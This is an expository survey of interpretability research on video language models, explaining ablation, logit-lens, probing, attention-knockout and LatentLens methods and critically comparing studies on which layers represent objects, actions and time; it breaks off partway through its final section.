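# How video language models represent objects, actions and time across their layers

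## How a video language model takes in video, and how its layers are examined

A video language model is a language model that accepts video frames alongside text and replies in words. A user can show it a clip of a kitchen and ask which object the person picked up, or what the person did first. Like other current language models, it is a transformer, a neural network made of a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, that all have the same design. Each layer takes in a long row of vectors, adjusts them and passes them on. The engineers who build the model know this design completely, but they don't know at which layer the vectors come to represent an object such as a towel or an action such as standing up, because the model learns the numbers inside its layers during training.

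Researchers have tried to find those layers in a small number of studies, most of them from 2025 and 2026, using methods borrowed from work on text models and single-image models. The methods require reading or altering the vectors inside the network, so outside researchers can apply them only to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models studied have between 4 and 34 billion parameters.

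### From frames to an answer

A program first samples frames from the clip and cuts each one into a grid of square patches. A vision encoder, a separate network already trained on images (CLIP is a common choice), turns each patch into a vector. A projector, sometimes just a single matrix, then converts each vector into the format of the language model's input. Each converted vector is called a video token and represents one patch of one frame. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) sampled 8 frames and used a 12 × 12 grid of tokens for each, which gives 144 tokens per frame and 1,152 for the video.

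Turning the question into vectors takes fewer steps. The model has a table with one fixed vector for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the program looks up each piece of the question there. Video tokens are vectors of the same length, but they match no entry in the table, so it takes experiments to find out what information they carry. They also make up most of the input. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (Gou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined models in which each frame takes more than 100 tokens and the entire text prompt takes fewer than 100.

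Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CIRCUITPROBE* that objects and actions take shape in the middle-to-late layers. "Circuit" in their title refers to a stage of analysis, though strictly the word means a set of components shown to carry out a task. They write the complete input as system tokens (the developer's standing instructions), then the video tokens frame by frame, then the question tokens. With, say, 20 system tokens and 30 question tokens, the input for the example video has 1,202 positions. The patch in the fifth row and seventh column of frame 3 is video token 343 (two full frames of 144, four full rows of 12, and 7 more), which is position 363 in the complete input.

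The number 363 doesn't identify the patch as part of the third frame, so developers supply the timing separately. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this. For LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3, a line of text before the visual input gives the video's length and number of frames, while Qwen2.5 uses explicit time codes.

Inside the stack, every position carries a vector called its hidden state, and each layer adds two corrections to it:

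hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention update + feed-forward update

The feed-forward update uses only the position's own vector, so only attention moves information from one position to another. Any information from the video that affects the answer must therefore have passed through attention at some layer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) based one of the field's main tools on this property of attention in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

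To compute the attention update, the model scores pairs of positions, turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages vectors with those weights:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

Q and K supply the scores, d is the number of entries in each of their vectors, and V supplies the vectors to be averaged. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. M is the causal mask, which adds 0 to a score when a position attends to itself or an earlier position, and minus infinity when it attends to a later one. Since the exponential of minus infinity is 0, later positions get no weight.

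Because of the mask, the tokens of frame 3 can draw on frames 1 to 3 but not on frames 4 to 8. Video tokens also can't draw on the question, because it comes after the video, so the hidden states at the 1,152 video positions are the same whatever the user asks. The model can therefore select what is relevant to the question only at the question's positions or at the last token.

The last token is the final position of the prompt. After the last layer, the model multiplies this token's hidden state by an output matrix and applies softmax to get the probability that each vocabulary entry is the first word of the answer. Experimenters often write the start of the answer themselves. For example, Zhang and colleagues supply "The object is" so that the next word has to name something.

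### Objects, places, actions and their order

Papers in this field use "spatiotemporal semantics" to cover which object is present, where it is, which action takes place, and in what order things happen. These differ in how much of the video they require. A single sharp frame can show which object is on the table, but telling whether a person is putting a jacket on or taking it off requires knowing the order of the frames, since the two clips may contain nearly the same frames in opposite order. Kim and colleagues chose their test questions with this in mind. The questions cover pairs of opposite actions, which of two actions came first, whether the scene changed from bedroom to street or the reverse, which way a cube moved, and how many objects were moving at the start.

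These differences also affect measurement. An experimenter can look for the word "towel" at the patches that show the towel. An action also has a word, but no bounding box to show which patches to check, and the order of two events has neither a word nor a box.

A researcher can ask three questions about what a model does with the towel. The first is whether information about the towel can be decoded from the vectors at a given layer. The second is whether that information is necessary, meaning that the model's answer changes when it is removed. The third is whether the information passes from one set of positions to another in given layers, which concerns its route. The answers can differ for the same towel, and answering all three questions takes more than one tool.

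### Token ablation

Token ablation tests necessity. The experimenter picks a set S of video tokens and puts an uninformative vector in the place of each:

new token i = x̄ if i is in S, and the old token i otherwise

Here x̄ is the average of the visual tokens from many unrelated images. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 images. If x̄ is (2, 1) and the towel's two tokens are (6, −1) and (5, 0), both become (2, 1). An average works better than zeros because visual tokens typically have much larger magnitudes than text tokens. A row of zeros would be unlike any input in training, and accuracy might fall for that reason rather than because the towel is missing.

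Suppose the towel fills a block of 4 × 3 patches in five of the eight frames. That makes 60 object tokens, about 5% of the video. If the model answered 100 such questions correctly before the replacement and 40 after it, accuracy has fallen by 60%. This drop has to be compared with a control that replaces 60 random tokens. If accuracy falls far less in the control, the larger drop is due to the tokens' location rather than their number.

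This kind of ablation changes the input before it reaches the first layer, so it can show which part of the frame contains the needed information, but not which layers use it.

### The logit lens

The logit lens tests what is decodable, and it does so in words. It takes the output matrix W that the model applies after its last layer and applies it early, to the hidden state h of any position after any layer:

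p = softmax(W h)

For example, a vocabulary might have three words, "towel", "bag" and "the", whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2). An early hidden state of (0, 1) gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2, and hence probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so "the" ranks first. If later layers change the state to (2, 1), the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and "towel" ranks first with 0.67. Repeating this calculation at each layer shows at which layer a word appears at a given position. Zhang and colleagues call this procedure semantic tracing. When the tokenizer splits a word into fragments, they add up the fragments' probabilities, which is sensible, although a fragment may belong to some other word.

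The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In a 48-layer version of the text model GPT-2, early layers often decoded to nonsense and later ones to words of roughly the right kind, with decent guesses at the next word already appearing by the middle of the network. According to the post, the lens can work because each layer adds a correction to the vector it receives, so vectors tend to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. A network that rotated its vectors at every layer could do the same computation, but the lens would produce nonsense.

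So a word that the lens doesn't show may still be present in another form. In one example from the post, a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens shows the word only in the last layers, so the model must have kept some record of it in the earlier ones.

Later lenses are designed to correct for this. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), fit a small correction for each layer before applying W. On the text model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens produced interpretable output before layer 21, where the plain lens produced none. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), point out that the correction introduces its own bias, because it is trained to match the model's final output and so can skip intermediate steps. They also describe a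 Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state would influence later outputs on average. Its readings are clearest in intermediate layers, roughly 38 to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. All these lenses read one vocabulary entry at a time, and the layer at which a word first appears depends partly on which lens is used.

### The linear probe

A linear probe also tests what is decodable, but the experimenter trains the decoder. For a yes-or-no property it computes

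probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and fits w and b on hidden states with known labels. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the state (2, 1) scores 1 and gets a probability of 0.73 that a towel is present; the state (0, 1) scores −1 and gets 0.27. The accuracy that counts is the accuracy on examples the probe has not seen. Alain and Bengio named the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

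The experimenter fits a new probe at every layer, so probes can still work when the coordinates change between layers. The property being probed also doesn't need to correspond to a word. This makes probes suited to studying the order of frames. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), a probe for the original position of frames in Qwen3-VL-4B reached an accuracy of 0.84 at layer 20, compared with 0.098 for guessing.

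Because a probe is fitted to data, it may memorise its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard check, due to Hewitt and Liang, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real task. A probe that scores 0.90 on the real task and 0.60 on the random one has a selectivity of 0.30, so the 0.90 alone would be misleadingly high. Low accuracy doesn't prove that information is absent, because a linear probe can miss information that persists in a nonlinear form. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own probe of the direction of time.

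Alain and Bengio found that linear separability rose steadily with depth in the networks they studied, and they attributed this to the last layer, whose task requires it. A curve that rises with depth is therefore not surprising by itself. Belinkov's main objection applies to every decoder, including the logit lens. The probe is separate from the model, so a probe's success at decoding a property does not show that the model uses that property.

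### Attention knockout

Attention knockout tests which route information takes between positions. The experimenter adds minus infinity to the attention scores between two chosen sets of positions, in chosen layers, just as the causal mask does for later positions. Suppose the last token has scores of 2 for the towel's patch, 1 for another patch and 0 for a question word. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the towel's patch sets its weight to 0 and raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27, because the weights must still sum to 1. A knockout therefore amplifies the remaining sources as well as removing the blocked one.

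The usual measure is the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

(probability after − probability before) / probability before × 100

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is −0.2/0.8, or −25%.

Geva and colleagues devised the method for text. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model should continue with "Apple", and they asked when information about the subject reaches the last position. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right word by up to 60%. They cautioned that this shows where information moves, which may not be where it is stored.

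They blocked windows of neighbouring layers, 9 at a time in GPT-2, and later work also blocks windows. Kim and colleagues explain that information gets around a window that is too narrow, because each layer only adds to what earlier layers have delivered. Gou and colleagues used windows of 4 layers. A wider window produces a stronger effect but locates it less precisely, so "layer 15 matters" usually means that a stretch of layers around 15 matters.

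Video adds attention routes that a knockout can block. Gou and colleagues distinguish attention from the text to the video, attention between frames, and attention within a frame. In the 8-frame example, the causal mask leaves 664,128 connections among the video tokens for each attention head, one of the parallel units into which a layer splits its attention. Of these, 580,608 (about 87%) run between different frames and 83,520 run within one. Blocking the cross-frame connections can test whether the answer depends on them.

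### What the tools found in single images

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applied ablation, the logit lens and knockout to single-image models before anyone had applied all three to video. It focused mainly on LLaVA 1.5, which turns an image into 576 visual tokens. It studied only the model's language component, which holds more than 95% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version.

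One open question was whether information about an object sits at the object's own patches or in "register tokens", background patches with unusually long vectors that seem to hold a summary of the whole image. The ablation used simple photographs with one small target object. To guard against answers guessed from context, it included only photographs where the model named the object in the original but failed once noise covered it. The model then had to describe the image, say whether the object was there, and, on a separate hand-made set of 100 images, answer questions like "What is on the bed?" The table gives the share of correct answers that LLaVA 1.5 lost.

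| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Highest attribution scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |

Attribution scores here come from a gradient method that ranks tokens by their influence on a "yes". Ablating the object's patches and their neighbours causes a clearly larger loss than ablating the tokens this stronger baseline selects. The information is local but extends slightly beyond the object's own patches, since including one ring of neighbouring patches more than doubles the loss. The percentages in the first two result columns are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests that they rest on about forty images, although the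 filtered set held 4,318. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern more strongly.

The logit lens gave a result that surprised Neo and colleagues. This model is never trained to predict the next word at an image position, yet in later layers the patches of a sweater decoded to fragments like "diam", presumably from "diamond", the pattern on the knitting. Over 170 images with larger objects, 23.7% of the object's positions decoded to the correct class word at the best layer, which was on average layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B the share was 6.5%, at an average layer of 25.1 of 29. The best layer was chosen separately for each image, so these percentages are upper estimates. Most object positions never decoded to the class word, though some decoded to a more specific word, which the count leaves out.

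To trace how object information reaches the last token, the researchers used the hand-made questions and blocked that token's attention to different parts of the image. Blocking the object and its adjacent tokens had almost no effect in layers 1 to 10 but reduced performance by 18% in layers 15 to 24. Blocking the rest of the image reduced performance by 12% in the early layers and had little effect later. They concluded that the model takes in context first, then extracts information about the object directly from its patches in the middle-to-late layers.

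The same experiments show that the three questions can have very different answers. Some background patches decoded to numbers that seemed to match how many apples were in a picture. Ablating those patches changed nothing in the description, and the numbers still appeared in the lens, so they were decodable without being necessary. In LLaVA, the projector's output decodes to nothing meaningful, yet replacing the right 33 tokens of it makes most answers wrong. The route the information takes is the least settled. Replacing the object's region made 87% of the open answers wrong, whereas blocking its direct path to the last token in every layer did so for only 33%. Much of the information must have reached the last token indirectly, most likely through the question's words, which also attend to the image.

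Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested that candidate with causal patching. They ran a model on two images with the same question but different answers, copied hidden states from the second run into the first, and measured how far the output moved towards the second answer. If the second answer's probability is 0.1 in the first run, 0.9 in the second and 0.7 after copying, the restoration score is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. Patching leaves the attention connections in place, so it comes closer to showing which one the model normally uses.

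In Qwen3-VL-4B, copying the question's hidden states had no effect on object naming at any layer. The last token took the object directly from the image, as Neo and colleagues had said. Information about the spatial relation between two objects went through the question's words instead. When the two sources conflicted, 98% of answers on synthetic images and 91% on photographs followed the text positions. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct path for object naming, the model switched to the path through the text and kept its performance. A small loss under knockout may therefore mean that the model has a substitute for the blocked path, even if it normally uses that path. The normal path also depended on the prompt, since listing the possible answers there shifted object naming towards the text.

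## The view that objects and actions take shape in the middle-to-late layers

Zhang and colleagues applied much of Neo and colleagues' study design to video. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, they concluded that a model forms its concepts of objects and actions in the middle-to-late layers and refines them there step by step. In the March 2026 revision, they claim only that the concepts become language-aligned in those layers, meaning that the model's own output matrix can turn the hidden states into the right words.

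The evidence for this view comes from token ablation, semantic tracing and text injection. Text injection replaces the object's patches with its name to test whether the model can work from a word instead of an image. The results suggest that a towel, for example, enters the language model as a visual pattern at known positions, and that those positions represent "towel" only many layers later. The main tests used 7-billion-parameter models from two open-weight families, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, with one image-trained and one video-trained variant from each.

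### The test questions

The questions come from *STAR* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with about 60,000 questions on 22,000 short clips of everyday activities, recorded in kitchens, bedrooms and other indoor scenes. A program generated the questions by filling in templates from annotations covering 28 objects and 111 actions. Zhang and colleagues used two of its question types: interaction questions, which ask what a person did, and sequence questions, which ask what the person did before or after something else.

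The researchers kept 641 questions, each with four key frames that show the object or action clearly. They dropped questions that could be answered with common sense or a single frame. They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly from the original frames but got wrong once they masked the object.

In the original benchmark, a model picks one of four answers. Zhang and colleagues instead asked open questions such as "Which object did the person throw in the video?" and supplied the start of the reply. They also asked yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a towel in this video?"

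The two question formats differ in difficulty. A model has to connect an object with an action to say which object a person threw, but it needs only one frame showing a towel to say whether there is a towel. The yes-or-no questions therefore don't test understanding of time, even though the researchers tried to exclude questions that a single frame could answer.

### Removing the object's tokens

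For the ablation, the researchers used the average vector from photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. They counted a token as an object token if its patch lies fully inside the object's bounding box. Because the box may cut off an edge of the object and neighbouring patches may carry some information about it, they also tried adding one or two rings of adjacent tokens.

As controls, they replaced random tokens and register tokens. They counted a token as a register token if its vector was more than two standard deviations longer than average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each model lost, first for open questions and then for yes-or-no questions.

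| Tokens replaced | Average number | LLaVA-NeXT, image-trained | LLaVA-NeXT, video-trained | LLaVA-OneVision, image-trained | LLaVA-OneVision, video-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 354 | 81.9 / 54.1 | 82.7 / 37.7 | 59.5 / 32.1 | 39.2 / 21.2 |
| Object and one ring | 476 | 90.0 / 65.5 | 87.5 / 50.7 | 66.4 / 46.7 | 47.4 / 32.9 |
| Object and two rings | 634 | 90.7 / 72.2 | 92.6 / 55.1 | 69.1 / 54.1 | 48.3 / 37.0 |
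| Register | 13 | 3.4 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 1.8 | 15.3 / 1.8 | 9.7 / 3.1 |
| Random | 100 | 2.3 / 0.9 | 2.3 / 1.6 | 14.8 / 2.0 | 9.5 / 2.9 |
| Random | 500 | 6.0 / 1.4 | 6.7 / 1.3 | 15.1 / 2.3 | 10.6 / 3.5 |
| Random | 900 | 10.6 / 2.0 | 10.7 / 1.6 | 14.7 / 2.8 | 9.6 / 2.9 |

The paper's best-known figure, a 92.6% drop for the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, comes from replacing the object and two rings of neighbours, an average of 573 tokens in this model family. Replacing 900 random tokens in the same model caused a 10.7% drop, so the location of the tokens clearly matters far more than their number. (The table's object token counts are averages over the two families. If both families count equally, the 634 in the third row means about 695 tokens for LLaVA-OneVision.)

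The size of the loss is harder to interpret because the researchers had already discarded every question that the model could answer with the object masked. This made a large loss likely, so the 92.6% figure can't be used to estimate how much a typical question about a video depends on one object.

The filter did not determine where the information would be after the frames passed through the vision encoder. Every patch can attend to every other patch inside the encoder, so information about the towel could have spread over the whole frame before it reached the language model. The experiment's main finding is that most of it evidently stayed close to the towel in LLaVA-NeXT, which agrees with what Neo and colleagues found for photographs.

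LLaVA-OneVision fits the pattern less well. Its video-trained variant still answered about half of the open questions after the researchers replaced the object's tokens and two rings of tokens around them. If they ran the filter on this model too, it had failed these same questions when they masked the object in the frames. The most likely explanation is that the encoder had already copied something about the object into more distant patches before the tokens were replaced, which it could not do when the object was masked. Replacing the second ring added less than one percentage point to the drop in accuracy, so the information the model still used was probably not just outside the first ring.

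The control results for LLaVA-OneVision are also odd. The image-trained variant lost 15.3% of the open answers when 13 register tokens were replaced and 14.7% when 900 random tokens were replaced. If missing information caused the loss, it should grow with the number of tokens. Because it doesn't, the cause is more likely the replacement procedure or the way the answers were scored. It would be fairer to compare the 59.5% loss for the object's tokens with this background of about 15% than with zero, which leaves roughly 44 percentage points for the object.

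In all four models, accuracy fell less on yes-or-no questions than on open questions. The object is in every original clip, so the right answer is always "yes", and a model that tends to say "yes" when unsure would still get many of these questions right.

Zhang and colleagues describe the object's 573 tokens as a "small set", but they would make up about a quarter of the video's tokens if each of the four frames takes 576, as an image does in LLaVA 1.5. The objects in Neo and colleagues' photographs covered only 2 to 4% of the image. The video study also lacks the image study's harder control, in which the researchers ablated the tokens with the highest attribution scores. Many random patches will show background that has no bearing on the question, so replacing the tokens of a different object in the same clip would better test whether the answer depends on this object in particular.

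### Putting a word in the object's place

Ablation shows that the model relies on information at the object's positions, but not what form that information takes. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced every object token with the vector for the object's name. For a towel, they used the vector for "towel" from the model's vocabulary table. They left the question and the rest of the video unchanged.

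With the object's tokens ablated, accuracy on open questions had fallen to 17.3%. With the word in their place it rose to 82.9%. On the scale used earlier for patching, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, that is

(82.9 − 17.3) / (100 − 17.3) = 0.79

The name made up for about four fifths of the loss. Accuracy fell when the researchers inserted the wrong name, so not just any vector from the vocabulary table would have helped.

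The two versions of the paper differ on how well the word works. In the first, Zhang and colleagues wrote that it often does better than the original visual tokens, but in the revision they write that it recovers only part of the loss. The figure of 82.9% supports the revision. The filter also keeps only questions that the model answers correctly from the original frames, so no substitute could have done better than the original. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to visual cues that the name leaves out. A word like "towel" doesn't include the towel's colour or how a hand is gripping it, which may help the model work out which object the person picked up.

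From this experiment, the researchers conclude that effective reasoning relies on "language-aligned conceptual representations" of objects. A simpler possible explanation is that the model copies the object's name from its input. The question asks for that name, and the researchers inserted it about three hundred times, so a model could reach 82.9% accuracy largely by copying it. Copying would also explain why inserting a wrong name lowers accuracy. Inserting the word at random positions, while leaving the object's positions ablated, could distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy recovered just as well, the model would be copying the word regardless of its position in the frame.

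Even on the stronger reading, text injection shows only that the model can use an object in the form of a word, not that it has to turn an image of a towel into that form before it can answer. The claim about middle-to-late layers depends on that conversion, and Zhang and colleagues turn to the logit lens for evidence about it.

### When the patches decode to the word

Semantic tracing applies the logit lens to the object's tokens after every layer. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result for each layer in two numbers:

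correspondence rate = object tokens whose top-ranked word is the target / all object tokens

answer probability = average probability of the target over all object tokens

Suppose a towel covers four tokens. At some layer, the first decodes to "towel" with a probability of 0.70. The second also decodes to "towel", but with a probability of only 0.20, and the rest is spread thinly over many other words. The third decodes to "cloth" with a probability of 0.45, and "towel" has 0.30. The fourth decodes to "the", and "towel" has a probability of 0. Two of the four tokens decode to "towel", so the correspondence rate is 0.50. The answer probability is the average probability of "towel" across the four tokens, (0.70 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0)/4, or 0.30. The third token raises the answer probability but not the correspondence rate, so the answer probability can detect a concept that does not yet rank first.

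In the first version of the paper, the researchers averaged over all visual tokens; in the revision, they averaged over only the object's tokens. If the video in the example had 12 more tokens with no trace of the towel, the older definition would give a correspondence rate of 2/16, or 0.125, and an answer probability of 0.075. The newer definition is better because, under the older one, a large towel would score higher than a small one even if the model represented both equally well. The heights of curves computed in the two ways are not comparable, but both kinds of curve can show the layer at which a concept begins to appear.

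Both measures stay low through the early layers and then rise steeply. The rise occurs in layers 25 to 30 of 32 in LLaVA-NeXT and in layers 20 to 25 of 28 in LLaVA-OneVision. For LLaVA-NeXT, this is the last quarter of the network, which is later than "middle-to-late" suggests. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT models show a similar late rise.

In the early layers, by contrast, the first image positions in one clip that the researchers traced decode to fragments such as "yter", "kwiet" and "assen", and most of these stay the same from layer 1 to layer 5. On the project's web page, Zhang and colleagues call the change that follows a "sharp phase transition" and name the layers where it happens the consolidation interval. They add that the model processes visual features before this interval, but its output layer can't decode them. The lens can support this claim, but not the stronger claim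 that the concepts do not yet exist.

The correspondence rate is also strict. In the clip with the fragments, a person throws a piece of clothing. The annotated answer is "clothes", and the model replies "Green shirt". A patch that decodes to "shirt" would count as a miss, although "shirt" is more precise. Neo and colleagues found patches in one photograph that decoded to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean, which a count of English words would also miss. A low rate in a given layer can therefore occur when the lens shows related words, not only when it shows nonsense.

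### Whether other methods find the same depth

A late rise could be an artifact of the logit lens, which uses the output matrix meant for the last layer and so may work best in late layers regardless of what the hidden states contain. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* and use a method that avoids the problem.

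They built a single-image model from CLIP and the language model Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers, and trained only the projector between them. The language model therefore never adapted to images, so any format it uses to represent a visual concept is one it had already learned from text.

To find out when visual tokens take on such a format, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden state as the sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions, called features. People or other models can often describe what a feature responds to, for instance dogs or dates. Other researchers had already trained such autoencoders for the layers of the text-only Gemma model. Venhoff and colleagues applied them to the hidden states at image positions and measured the error:

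error at a layer = average over visual tokens of ‖hidden state − rebuilt hidden state‖²

The squared error is 1 if the autoencoder rebuilds the state (3, 1) as (2, 1), and 5 if it rebuilds the state as (1, 0). A large error means the features learned from text describe the visual token badly.

They ran this measurement on 5,000 examples and also counted how many features were active at once. On another 1,000 examples, they took the three most active features in each image, leaving out features that respond to almost anything, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' descriptions matched something in the image. With depth, the errors fell, fewer features were active, and the descriptions matched the images much more often, until all three measures levelled off around layer 18 of 26.

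This is the best independent support for the view of Zhang and colleagues, because each layer has its own sparse autoencoder, which does not depend on the output matrix. However, the autoencoders were trained on text, so a large error in the early layers shows only that visual tokens are unlike text there. The tokens could still carry plenty of information in another format. Keeping the language model fixed may also delay the match to later layers. Most video language models train the language model too, so it can adapt to visual input sooner. Keeping it fixed also lowered accuracy. This model scored 39.6% on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, against 62.0% for LLaVA 1.5.

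The estimates of depth from these studies and from the image study of Neo and colleagues lie fairly close together.

| Model | Input | Measure | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B (Zhang and colleagues) | Video | Steep rise in the logit lens | 25–30 of 32 | 78–94% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B (Zhang and colleagues) | Video | Steep rise in the logit lens | 20–25 of 28 | 71–89% |
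| LLaVA 1.5 (Neo and colleagues) | Images | Best layer in the logit lens | 25.7 of 33 | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B (Neo and colleagues) | Images | Best layer in the logit lens | 25.1 of 29 | 87% |
| CLIP with Gemma-2-2b-it (Venhoff and colleagues) | Images | Sparse autoencoder measures level off | 18 of 26 | 69% |

The rows measure different events, since a curve begins to rise some layers before it peaks or levels off. Qwen2-VL-2B is a partial exception to the middle-to-late pattern, because Neo and colleagues found that some of its patches decoded to the right word even in early layers. They suspect that its more elaborate projector delivers visual tokens in a format closer to that of words.

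A more recent study casts doubt on the idea of one interval that holds for all concepts. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, applied the logit lens to about 6,000 photographs in LLaVA-1.6-7B, which is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They looked for objects and for their colours, materials and shapes. Instead of asking whether the right word ranks first in the whole vocabulary, they asked whether it ranks above its rivals:

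score at a token = share of competing words that rank below the target

If "yellow" ranks 400th in the vocabulary for a patch of a yellow car, "red" 900th and "blue" 2,000th, the score is 1 because "yellow" ranks above the other two colors. The correspondence rate would be 0 because 399 other words rank above "yellow". A classifier that combined such scores from all layers predicted whether the evidence for an object and its attribute was present, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

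With this more sensitive measure, Veikherman and colleagues found no universal layer at which visual evidence becomes accessible; the layer depended heavily on the model and the attribute. They used still images and did not test actions, so the result doesn't directly contradict the curves for video. It does suggest that the transition looks sharp partly because one word had to outrank every other word in the vocabulary.

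They also estimated that the evidence for the right answer was present at the visual tokens in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. A concept can therefore be decodable without determining the answer, even in models where the lens works well.

### The evidence for actions

Zhang and colleagues conclude that action words, like object words, become decodable mainly in the middle-to-late layers, but they have less evidence for actions. The ablation could remove a towel but not the act of folding it, because an action has no bounding box. Text injection likewise inserted only the names of objects. The case for actions therefore rests on the logit lens, with no matching test of whether the model depends on the information the lens decodes.

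The measurement also suits actions less well than objects. In the revision, the researchers look for the action's word at the object's tokens, such as "throw" at the patches that show the shirt. This could work, because a later frame's tokens can collect information about movement from earlier frames. But the person's arm may show as much of the action as the shirt does, and the arm can lie outside the box. Verbs also take more forms than most nouns, and the target covers only the fragments of a single word, so a patch that decodes to "tossed" would not count towards "throw".

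Actions are also hard to distinguish from associations. Wu and colleagues note that some pairs, such as "wear" with "clothes" or "grasp" with "doorknob", occur so often in everyday video that a model can guess one from the other. They rebalanced their questions to prevent such guesses, but that doesn't change what a language model has learned about doorknobs from text. If the patches of a doorknob decode to "grasp" in layer 27, the model may have detected a hand closing around it, or it may only have recognised a doorknob. Tracing the same object through clips in which people do different things with it would distinguish these two possibilities.

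Many action words describe something a still frame can show. A person who is sitting looks seated in every frame, so the word "sitting" can become decodable without any comparison between frames. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote of "specialized functional localization for spatiotemporal semantics" in the middle-to-late layers, which suggests that these layers deal with time as well as content. After testing the models on reordered frames, they wrote in the revision that the behaviour looks more like adding up the states seen in individual frames than explicitly representing their order.

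## The view that visual tokens carry readable meaning from the first layer

The late rise in Zhang and colleagues' curves comes from comparing each hidden state with the model's output matrix. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared hidden states with the vectors that the same language model produces, at several depths, for words in ordinary sentences. By this comparison, most visual tokens in single-image models already have a readable meaning at layer 0, the input to the language model.

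### Comparing a patch with words in context

A lens of this kind scores a hidden state against a reference vector for each candidate description and returns the descriptions with the highest scores. For the logit lens, the candidates are the vocabulary entries and the reference vectors are the rows of the output matrix. A variant called EmbeddingLens uses the input word vectors instead. Both use the same reference vectors at every layer, although a hidden state at layer 10 may resemble neither the model's input nor its output.

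LatentLens uses the language model's own hidden states for text as its references. Krojer and colleagues took 2.99 million short captions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people described individual regions ("multiple cows standing in a field"). They ran the captions through the language model without any image and stored the hidden states of the words at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and at the last two layers. To save memory, they kept at most 20 vectors per vocabulary entry at each layer. The stored vectors take up about 26 GB for each language model.

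To interpret a patch, they compute the cosine similarity between its hidden state h and every stored vector r:

cosine similarity = h·r / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on their lengths, which is useful because the vectors for visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times longer than those for text tokens.

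Suppose a patch shows the clock on a church tower and has the hidden state (30, 40). One stored caption reads "stone tower with gold clocks". The vector for "clocks" might be (5, 0) at layer 1, where it mostly represents the word alone, and (4, 3) at layer 8, where it also reflects the words before it. The causal mask prevents any later words from affecting these vectors. Their cosine similarities to the patch's hidden state are 0.60 and 0.96, so the layer-8 vector is the better match, even if the patch is still at layer 0. The lens returns "clocks" along with its caption.

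For a patch of a church tower, LatentLens returned phrases such as "large tower with clocks" at every layer, while the logit lens gave a few sensible words at a late layer. In a sample of 50 readable patches, the researchers judged that the surrounding phrase improved on the single word in 64% of cases and was misleading in 8%.

LatentLens and the logit lens also differ on images of printed words. On a patch containing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato" or "es". Both could follow "couch" in a text, and the logit lens uses the output matrix, whose function is to predict the next word. An odd word from the logit lens can therefore be a prediction, and the patch's own content may still be present.

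### Results in fifteen models

The researchers built nine models by pairing three language models (OLMo-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the projector, on detailed image captions. They also tested six finished models from the Molmo, LLaVA and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

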